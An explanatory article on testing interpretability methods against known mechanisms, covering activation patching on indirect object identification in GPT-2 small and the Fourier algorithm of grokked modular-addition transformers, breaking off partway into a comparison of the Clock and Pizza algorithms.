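# Calibrating interpretability methods on known problems: modular addition, induction heads and indirect object identification

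## Why researchers test interpretability methods on solved problems

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its output. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, and training then produces the computation by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Working out the computation from those numbers is hard. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote several of the field's standard papers, compared the work to recovering source code from a compiled program.

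Researchers have many interpretability techniques but few ways to tell whether a given technique works. When a method identifies five components of a language model as the cause of some behaviour, there is usually no known answer to compare them with. One response is to run the method first on a problem with a known answer, to learn how it errs and what size of result to expect. This is calibration in the sense used for instruments, not for probabilities. The known answer is the mechanism people believe the network has, either because earlier analysis worked it out or because someone deliberately built it into the network.

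Researchers often test interpretability methods on three solved problems. In modular addition, a tiny network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a study of how to evaluate interpretability research, includes all three among its replication tasks.

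### The parts of a transformer

The networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "nappies" takes two, in an example of Nanda's. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and carries one such list per position through a stack of layers. Researchers call this running set of numbers the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out, the end state is a sum:

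final stream = embeddings + outputs of all attention layers + outputs of all MLP layers

If we ignore a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the output is a sum of contributions from single components. This makes the work feasible, because a researcher can separate the contributions, then change one and see what happens.

An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the head then copies a transformed version of the content from the heavily weighted positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the numbers there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.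 After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is very small by present standards. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Papers refer to a head by its layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. The circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2022 for indirect object identification (IOI) contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

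### Ablation and activation patching on one prompt

Given the prompt about Mary and John, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". The simplest experiment for finding which heads cause this is ablation, which means removing a head's contribution and checking whether the prediction gets worse. Researchers can remove it in three ways. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on some other input.

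Zero ablation is the crudest of these. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an internal value, so the mean is a slightly more principled choice. Zeros can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce, and *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on an interpretability software library, warns of this for the library's own zero-ablation mode. The choice of replacement value can reverse a ranking of methods.

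Activation patching is more selective. In the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, it takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one detail, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and record the logits. The right answer is now "John".
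3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at head 9.9, say, overwrite the head's output with the value stored in step 1. Everything later in the network proceeds from the altered value.

The researcher compares the logits from steps 2 and 3, then repeats step 3 for the other 143 heads. If a patch moves the prediction towards "Mary", the patched head's output carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

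Activation patching can only find components whose activity differs between the two prompts. In indirect object identification, both prompts call for a name, so a head that only signals that a name comes next gives much the same output in both runs, and patching it has little or no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making a small change in the corrupted prompt to narrow down what each component tracks, and replacing all the names to help find and confirm every relevant component.

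Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising, also called resample ablation, copies in the opposite direction to test whether the behaviour depends on the component. The two can give opposite results. Suppose a component C works if either A or B supplies the signal. Noising only one of them changes nothing because the other still supplies the signal, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither matters. Denoising would find both. If C instead needs A and B together, noising finds both and denoising finds neither. The either-or case occurs in GPT-2 small, where backup heads partly compensate when researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the name.

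### From logits to a score

Researchers usually measure the effect of a patch by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer (here, "Mary" minus "John"). The subtraction cancels any effect that raises both logits equally. Logits also suit a network that adds its components' outputs together. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, but its contribution to the logit is 2 in either case.

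To compare across prompts and models, researchers put the logit difference on a common scale:

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour in full. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 13.0 | +3.0 |
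| Corrupted | 13.5 | 15.5 | −2.0 |
| Corrupted, one head patched | 14.0 | 15.0 | −1.0 |

The score is (−1.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.2, so this head restores a fifth of the gap. The model still ranks "John" above "Mary", so counting only correct answers would give the head a score of zero.

If a patch wrecks the computation so that both names end up with a logit of 12.0, the logit difference is 0 and the score is (0 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.4, twice that of the useful head. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend checking the separate logits, which here show that the logit of "Mary" fell from 13.5 to 12.0. Barez and colleagues warn that when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, dividing by that small difference inflates noise, and scores can land far above 1 or below 0. Averaging over many prompts helps. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 and counted a head as detected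 only if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean.

### What a known answer rules out

Suppose a method reports something odd on a new problem. Perhaps the model really is odd. Perhaps the method misleads, or the code has a bug. Nothing in the result itself tells these apart. On a solved problem the first explanation drops out, and the fault has to lie with the method or the code. (This holds only as far as the known answer is right, and researchers have since disputed parts of the answers for both modular addition and IOI.)

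Zhang and Nanda found such a case when they reran the search for the IOI circuit with two kinds of corruption. One swapped names, and the other added random noise to the embedding of the repeated name. With the noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm performance on the task. Wang and colleagues had already given evidence that this head helps by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling the repetition. The anomaly disappeared with swapped names. On an unsolved problem, the noise result would have looked like a discovery about GPT-2, but Zhang and Nanda had an answer to compare it with and could suspect the noise, which probably gives this very early head input unlike any real token's.

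That is a false detection, one of four things a replication can reveal. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in the field, explains that false detections can also arise because a patched value can act through dormant or parallel pathways, so a measurable effect does not show which pathway the model normally uses.

Faulty code is the most mundane of the four and probably the most common. A script that reads the wrong token position still produces a plausible heat map, but on IOI researchers can see that it highlights the wrong heads. Software developers therefore use IOI to test their code. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a library of thirteen circuit-finding algorithms, seven of which they have so far validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

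Testing on solved problems also shows which mechanisms a method misses. The IOI circuit has three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Using the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three, whichever corruption they chose. A newer method, the automated search in *S³martCirc* (2026), recovered four of eight nodes from the published circuit. Someone who knows these results will treat such a method's output on a new problem as a partial list, and will not take a head's absence as evidence that it does nothing.

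Finally, solved problems show researchers how large an effect normally is. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured noising effects in the IOI circuit over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Noising head 9.9, one of the name movers, lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, compared with roughly 4.8 for all 26 heads of the circuit together. A researcher who expected a main component to account for a third of the behaviour would dismiss that result. For whole circuits, Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour, so 70 percent is ordinary for a new circuit, while 99 percent is high enough to warrant checking for a mistake.

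### Positive and negative controls

A solved problem is a positive control, a case where a sound method should find the mechanism. Passing this test proves little by itself, because a method that reports a mechanism in every network would also pass. A negative control is a case where a sound method should find nothing, such as an untrained network. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives in science done with AI, measures the strength of a positive result as its probability when the claim is true divided by its probability when the claim is false. If a hypothetical method reported a mechanism in 90 percent of networks that have it and 60 percent of those that lack it, the ratio would be 1.5, and its positive reports would be weak evidence.

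One of Seth and colleagues' experiments shows why it matters to compare a circuit with randomly chosen weights. They fine-tuned a Llama model on yes-or-no questions but let training change only the 30 percent of weights that a circuit-finding method had marked as most important. Accuracy rose from 0.413 to 0.697, but training a random 30 percent gave 0.667. Over 16 such comparisons, with several methods and models, the average advantage of the circuit over a random choice was −0.001.

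Good negative controls are hard to build. An ideal control would remove the mechanism and leave everything else unchanged, but *Phantom Evidence* acknowledges that this is not always possible. An untrained network lacks induction heads, but it also lacks everything else that training produces, so a method that correctly finds no induction heads there may still report false positives in a trained network.

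### Which problems are suitable

A good calibration problem has an output that researchers can score without judgement, such as the gap between two logits. Each run must take little compute, because researchers need to repeat it under many settings. The weights and code need to be public, or researchers can't tell whether they disagree about the model or the setup. The known answer should rest on checks independent of the method under test. For example, it would be circular to test a patching method against a circuit supported only by patching.

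The problem should also have known traps, because researchers can't distinguish good methods from bad ones on a problem where every method succeeds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small networks compiled from hand-written programs. In 99 of them, they found practically none of the interaction between components that hides backup heads in GPT-2, so a method could do well on those 99 and still fail on a language model.

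Modular addition does best on the first points because the network is small enough for anyone to train, each sum has one right answer, and researchers can write the learned algorithm down as mathematics. However, it is also the furthest of the three from a language model. Induction heads offer the quickest test and the widest choice of models. Nanda said in 2023 that they had been found in every transformer examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. But the known answer is less complete because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the mechanism becomes more complicated in larger models.

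IOI has the most features that can mislead a method, including backup heads and heads that push towards the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider its circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because Wang and colleagues worked it out by hand and ablated whole groups of heads together. *ObserverBench* (2026) therefore treats the circuit as known and makes no new claim about it. Because the circuit is also famous, an AI agent that appears to rediscover it may only be remembering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude recited the circuit from memory when asked.

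### Repeating, rebuilding and extending

"Replication" can mean rerunning the original code or rebuilding the experiment from the paper's description. Rerunning the code checks that it produces the published numbers and that one's own installation works, but it can't expose errors in the code because it repeats them. Rebuilding the experiment can reveal those errors, as well as choices the paper never mentioned, such as the exact position of a patch. Agreement between two separately written programs is much better evidence against a bug than agreement between two runs of the same program.

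If a result changes when researchers extend it to a new model, the new model may work differently or their code may have a bug, which is a reason to repeat the original result first. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) did this in reproducing a study of how language models handle facts and counterfactuals. The original code was scattered over several branches, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they ran properly. After reworking the code, the team repeated the experiments on the original two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, then ran them on Llama 3.1 8B. The main findings held up on the original two, but the attention heads in Llama were far less specialised. Since the reworked code had reproduced the earlier results, that difference is more likely to come from the model than from a bug.

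## Modular addition: a small network whose algorithm can be written down

In addition modulo 113, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can run a trained network on all of them and record every number it computes, which isn't possible with a language model. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used these records to work out how a one-layer transformer does the task, and arrived at a formula for its logits.

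### The recipe

The network receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and produces 113 logits at the position of "=", one for each possible answer. These are the settings of the main run:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Modulus | 113 |
| Layers | 1, without layer normalisation |
| Width of the residual stream | 128 |
| Attention heads | 4, of 32 dimensions each |
| MLP | 512 neurons, ReLU |
| Training data | 30% of all pairs (3,830); the other 8,939 serve as the test set |
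| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1 |
| Length of training | 40,000 epochs, all training pairs in every step |

A neuron is one of the 512 intermediate numbers in the MLP layer. ReLU, the layer's nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs. AdamW is a standard procedure for adjusting the weights. Its weight decay setting shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss.

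The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over many sums. A network that gives equal probability to all 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. The trained network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it gave the right answer a probability very close to 1 on practically every sum.

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* is a public rerun that includes 400 saved checkpoints. The run took about 21 minutes on one L4 graphics card and takes roughly three hours on an ordinary processor.

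### Grokking

In 575-lab's rerun, the network got more than 99 percent of its training sums right by epoch 136. Its accuracy on sums outside the training set stayed near chance for thousands of epochs, then passed 90 percent at epoch 10,017. Nanda and colleagues' networks also generalised at around epoch 10,000. This late jump from memorising the training examples to solving unseen ones is called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several small algorithmic tasks.

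Nanda and colleagues offer an explanation, which they label speculative. The network can fit its training data by memorising each sum or by learning a general rule. Memorising takes more total weight as the number of sums grows, while the rule takes the same amount however many there are, but training reaches the rule more slowly. So the network memorises first. Once the training loss is close to zero, weight decay keeps pushing the network towards a solution with less total weight, which the rule provides. Balcells (2024) re-analysed a saved training run in *Grokking Modular Addition* and found that the sum of the squared weights was about 3.5 times larger just after memorisation than after grokking, which fits this account.

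The jump appears only within a narrow range of settings. The network grokked when trained on 30 to 50 percent of the pairs. With 60 percent or more it generalised straight away, and with 10 or 20 percent it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

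The modulus also affects whether and when the network generalises. At modulus 53, with 30 percent of the pairs used for training, the network never generalised at the standard weight decay of 1 and needed a weight decay of 5. 575-lab got modulus 53 to grok with weight decay 1, but trained on half of the pairs. At modulus 401 the network generalised immediately, probably because 30 percent of 401 × 401 pairs is a lot of data. A replicator who sees no jump should therefore check the data fraction and weight decay before suspecting the analysis code.

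Two numbers in the paper's appendix are probably swapped. One sentence gives about 3,000 epochs to grok with weight decay 0.3 and 20,000 with 3.0, but the same sentence begins by stating that less weight decay makes grokking slower, and the caption of the matching plot agrees.

### From numbers to angles and back

On a clock face with the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around it, adding b means moving the hand b steps further. After 113 steps the hand is back where it began, so its position always gives the remainder of the sum after division by 113.

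The trained network uses several such clocks at once. On the clock with frequency k, each step turns the hand through k/113 of a full circle, which is an angle of w = 2πk/113. In the main run k was 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. For each of them, the computation goes as follows:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). This is easy, because an embedding is a lookup table and can store any value for each of the 113 numbers.
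2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn the hand back by c steps:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

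A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For every key frequency that happens when c equals a + b modulo 113, so the right answer gets the highest logit. (The paper misprints the first identity in step 2, with cos(wa) where cos(wb) should be, and Balcells's write-up has a wrong sign in the formula for the cosine of a sum. It is worth testing one's own version on a few numbers.)

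Step 3 needs only multiplication by constants, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input and can be stored in the weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two values that both depend on the input, and most of a transformer only adds and rescales. Part of this multiplication happens in the attention layer, where a head multiplies the content it copies by an attention weight. In this network, both vary sinusoidally with the inputs. Two of the four heads compute products this way, while the other two mainly amplify the embeddings.

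The MLP also produces products, through ReLU. For example, ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) is roughly 0.71 + 0.70 cos x + 0.70 cos y + 0.43 cos x cos y, which has a product term that the input lacks. Balcells took this step on trust from course materials that described their own argument for it as handwavy.

### A worked example: 50 + 80

The right answer is 17. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the logits of four candidate answers are:

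| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The table also shows why one clock is not enough. At frequency 14, eight steps come to 112/113 of a full turn, so 25 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, 17. With so small a margin, the network would need enormous weights to give 17 a high probability, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Frequency 35 points almost the opposite way at 25, so adding it brings 25's total far below 17's. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, sixteen steps to either side of 17, and they score only 2.59 against 5 for 17.

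The real network gives frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times as much weight as the other three.

### Why Nanda and colleagues believe the network does this

Many algorithms could produce correct sums, so correct answers alone don't show that the network uses this one. Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence of it inside the network in four ways.

The analysis began by looking for periodicity. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. For 113 numbers there are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k describe the same wave. A table of arbitrary numbers would have some strength at all 56, but the embedding had appreciable strength at only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The attention pattern of the first head repeated at frequency 35, and the activation of the first neuron at 42. The logits,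 analysed as a function of both inputs, had only 20 components of appreciable size, four for each of the five frequencies.

That shows which waves are present but not what the network does with them. To find out, Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix, which converts the residual stream into logits. The product, called the neuron-logit map, takes the activations of the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Its rank could have been as high as 113, meaning that the logits would depend on 113 independent combinations of neuron activations. Instead, its rank was approximately 10, with a cosine and a sine component for each key frequency. Subtracting those ten components left under 0.55 percent of the matrix's norm.

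The algorithm also predicts that the neurons should contain the cosine or sine of w(a+b) along each of those ten directions. A single wave of that form explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance in each direction. Nanda and colleagues then fitted the formula in step 4 to the logits, using five free coefficients, and it accounted for 95 percent of the variance across about 1.4 million logits.

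For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6 percent), a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance. The frequencies also stay separate in the neurons' effects on the logits. For instance, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost only through waves of frequency 14.

All of this is description, and a pattern can be real without the network depending on it. The ablations test that directly. The table gives the loss after each intervention on the main network:

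| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the five-coefficient formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the MLP's skip connection | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |
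| Remove the attention heads' output | 24.3 |

Removing the ten directions raises the network's loss above 4.73, the loss from guessing uniformly, while removing everything else lowers the loss below that of the intact network. This improvement suggests that the other frequencies are leftover noise. It is also strong evidence for the algorithm, because replacing the network's computation with a description that missed something important would raise the loss.

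### How large an effect counts

The middle rows of that table need more careful reading. Keeping only the key frequencies lowers the loss by 70 percent, which Nanda and colleagues count as evidence for the algorithm. Removing the skip connection, the path by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP, nearly quadruples the loss, but they set this aside because the starting loss is so small and accuracy does not change. Both readings are reasonable. But when the loss is this close to zero, a tiny change in confidence can be a large percentage change, which readers can either count as evidence or dismiss, so a replicator should also record accuracy and the absolute loss.

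The effect of removing one key frequency shows the same ambiguity. Nanda and colleagues report a significant increase in loss for each of the five and conclude that all are necessary. Balcells, who removed each frequency's contribution through the neurons tuned to it, got these losses:

| Frequency removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002 |
| 14 | 0.0002 |
| 35 | 0.0005 |
| 41 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 0.0052 |
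| 52 | 0.0244 |

Balcells concluded that removing any single frequency would not be catastrophic. Even the smallest resulting loss is a thousand times the original, but a loss of 0.0244 still means the network assigns the right answer a probability of about 98 percent.

The algorithm explains why removing a single frequency does limited damage, and why removing frequency 52 does the most. In the worked example, frequency 52 is the only one that lowers the score of the wrong answer 33. Without it, 17 scores 4 and 33 scores 3.24, so the margin falls from 2.41 to 0.76. Without frequency 14, the margin over the closest rival is still 1.46. The network is a good test for ablation methods because removing one part at a time understates what the parts do together, and the formula shows by how much.

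### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they applied two measures to the saved checkpoints to find when the algorithm appeared.

To measure restricted loss, the researcher applies a Fourier transform to the logits, keeps only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and computes the loss from the result. If this loss is low, the general algorithm already works, even if noise from memorisation still hides it.

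Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums with only the key frequencies removed. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing a few has little effect on them. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network now relies on the general algorithm even for sums it once memorised.

In the main run these measures divided training into three phases:

- **Memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall together. Test loss and restricted loss stay high, so the network does not yet use the key frequencies.
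- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss barely move, and anyone watching only those would think that nothing was happening. But excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall, and the total size of the weights shrinks.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The weights shrink sharply as weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly drops.

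So the sudden jump comes at the end of a gradual change, which counts against the idea that training changes the network at random until it happens to reach the rule. Balcells's re-analysis supports this, though it used data from the same kind of saved run and much of the original code. In that re-analysis, the excluded losses began to rise at around epoch 1,400, and all the final frequencies were visible in the embedding by epoch 7,000.

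575-lab followed the embeddings of an independently trained network and found a less tidy sequence. It measured purity, the share of the signal in a frequency's plane that oscillates at that frequency. One of the four circles passed 90 percent purity at epoch 4,100, and the other three at epochs 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300. Test accuracy jumped at epoch 10,017. These timings suggest that much of the circuit was still taking shape when test accuracy rose. They do not contradict the three phases, because purity is a stricter test than the presence of a frequency.

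Both of Nanda and colleagues' measures require the researcher to know the final frequencies before computing them. This requirement can be avoided for excluded loss by computing it for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which gave broadly similar curves. Even so, Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### What differs from run to run

Someone who repeats the training will probably not find the same frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), because both the frequencies and how many there are depend on the random starting weights. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with other seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Two public reruns add further variation: one by 575-lab, and *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, a model published with its training history. All the runs below use modulus 113 and the same architecture.

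| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Nanda and colleagues, seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Nanda and colleagues, seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Nanda and colleagues, seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Nanda and colleagues, seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |
| 575-lab, published run | 21, 26, 34, 44 |
| 575-lab, earlier run | 6, 21, 26, 34, 44 |
| *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* | 9, 33, 36, 38, 55 |

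575-lab's two runs used the same settings, seed and training pairs, but the earlier one ended with an extra frequency and a test accuracy of 0.9984 instead of 1.0000. 575-lab attributes this to the graphics card, which can add numbers in a different order from one session to the next. The resulting tiny rounding differences can grow over 40,000 steps into a different solution. Fixing the seed is therefore not enough to reproduce a particular set of frequencies.

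The frequencies also give a quick check on whether a replication trained a new network. There are 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so a replication that matches the main run exactly almost certainly loaded the original weights. Balcells found the same five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), with 433 neurons tuned to them, because the notebook downloads a saved run. This result tests the analysis code well but adds no evidence about what a newly trained network would learn.

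The later phases also came at different times in Nanda and colleagues' five networks, although all five had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400. In *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, memorisation took about 1,500 epochs and cleanup ran from roughly epoch 13,300 to 16,600, well after cleanup in the main run. A run that has not generalised by epoch 10,000 may just need more training.

### What a replication should match

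The periodicity, the sparse spectrum and the effects of ablation recur far more reliably. In Nanda and colleagues' four extra networks, removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, about 85 percent of neurons followed a single frequency, compared with 84.6 percent in the original.

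Networks with a different architecture or training setup match this description less closely. Nanda and colleagues varied the amount of data, the modulus and the number of layers, and concluded that every network trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of the algorithm, though other researchers have since described different algorithms in similar networks. The formula usually explained between 84 and 99 percent of the variance in the logits. One network, trained on 80 percent of the pairs, had only two key frequencies and a fit of 63.9 percent, yet its test loss was below 10⁻⁶. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay used up to nine frequencies, and their embeddings were not sparse. A sparse embedding is therefore expected with weight decay, but a network trained another way may still use waves without having one.

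Simpler networks without attention also learn periodic solutions. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP with 24 neurons to add modulo 67. In the run they illustrate, it learned frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. They had to build one of the weight matrices as a product of two smaller ones because the network never generalised without this change, even with weight decay.

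*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared a transformer with two MLPs at modulus 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5 percent of the embedding's energy in the transformer and about 75 percent in the MLPs. The study calls sparsity universal among networks that have grokked this task, but one seed per architecture is weak evidence for that. The transformer's top five also include frequency 0, which is a constant, so the number of clocks is at most four. The two MLPs shared frequencies 6 and 21, which the study suggests may point to a common solution, but frequencies vary so much between seeds that it would take more runs to rule out coincidence.

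The rule for choosing key frequencies also affects the result. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) retrained the modulus-113 network from six seeds and took the five strongest frequencies in each embedding. Always taking five makes the runs easy to compare, but the list for a network with three or four key frequencies will then include one or two weak ones. A network can have even fewer key frequencies. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) analysed a transformer with only two, 1 and 12. Nanda and colleagues instead took every frequency with a non-trivial coefficient in the neuron-logit map, which lets the number vary and excludes frequencies that are present in the embedding but unused later. The 2026 study also warns against treating the same frequency in two different networks, such as 42, as the same learned object.

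In 575-lab's rerun, principal component analysis (PCA) missed a mechanism known to be there. PCA looks for the directions in which data vary most, and researchers often plot the top two. The trained network placed its numbers on four circles of similar strength, but 575-lab's plot showed a shapeless cloud, which looked the same at the start of training as after the network had reached 100 percent accuracy. The top two components mixed all four circles and held only 30 percent of the variance. When 575-lab projected the same embeddings onto one frequency at a time, it found four clean circles, with purities of 97.6 to 99.6 percent.

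### Nanda's later view of the result

Nanda later reviewed the work in a comment on Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post that preceded the paper. He was proud of the result as proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but he gave several reasons why he thought people overrated it.

The techniques were specific to modular addition and Fourier analysis, and Nanda considers them of little use on real models but hopes they might help explain how language models add. Grokking disappears with slightly more or less data and takes a huge number of passes over the same examples, so Nanda thinks it is a misleading picture of how language models learn. People also underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret. Nanda described further work on small algorithmic tasks as "largely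 played out" unless the task captures an important property of real models.

The first point matters most for calibration. A Fourier transform works here because the answer consists of waves, and anyone who applies one to a new problem has already guessed that its answer does too. A test of a general method should require it to find the structure without that hint, which PCA failed to do.

Nanda adds that even this network has details that nobody fully understood. One example, from Balcells's analysis, is a group of 79 neurons that are active on nearly every input and don't closely follow any single frequency. When Balcells reduced the other neurons to their key frequencies and then dropped these 79, the loss rose from 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so they evidently contribute something that the published algorithm does not account for.

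## Disagreements over what modular addition networks compute

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small change to the attention layer gives a network that adds just as accurately and still represents numbers as points on circles, but computes the sum with a different algorithm. The paper named this algorithm the Pizza and the earlier one, found by Nanda and colleagues, the Clock.

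### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had every attention weight fixed at the same value, so their attention layer could add the two embeddings but not multiply them.

The Clock multiplies values that depend on the two numbers, while the Pizza uses the midpoint between their positions on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The sum 7 + 11 also comes to 6, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Every pair that sums to 6 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9, and every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on. The Pizza is named for the regions around these lines, which look like slices of pizza.

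For each frequency, the computation has four steps:

1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. The attention layer averages the two points. The midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) times (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. The MLP doubles the angle, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. This suits ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
4. The output weights compare the result with each candidate answer c.

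The logits that each algorithm gives are:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs even though their sums differ. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and the errors occurred at particular values of a − b. Using several circles fixes most of these errors, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

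### Telling the two apart

Both kinds of network have circular embeddings and add correctly, so Zhong and colleagues needed measurements on which the formulas disagree. They defined two.

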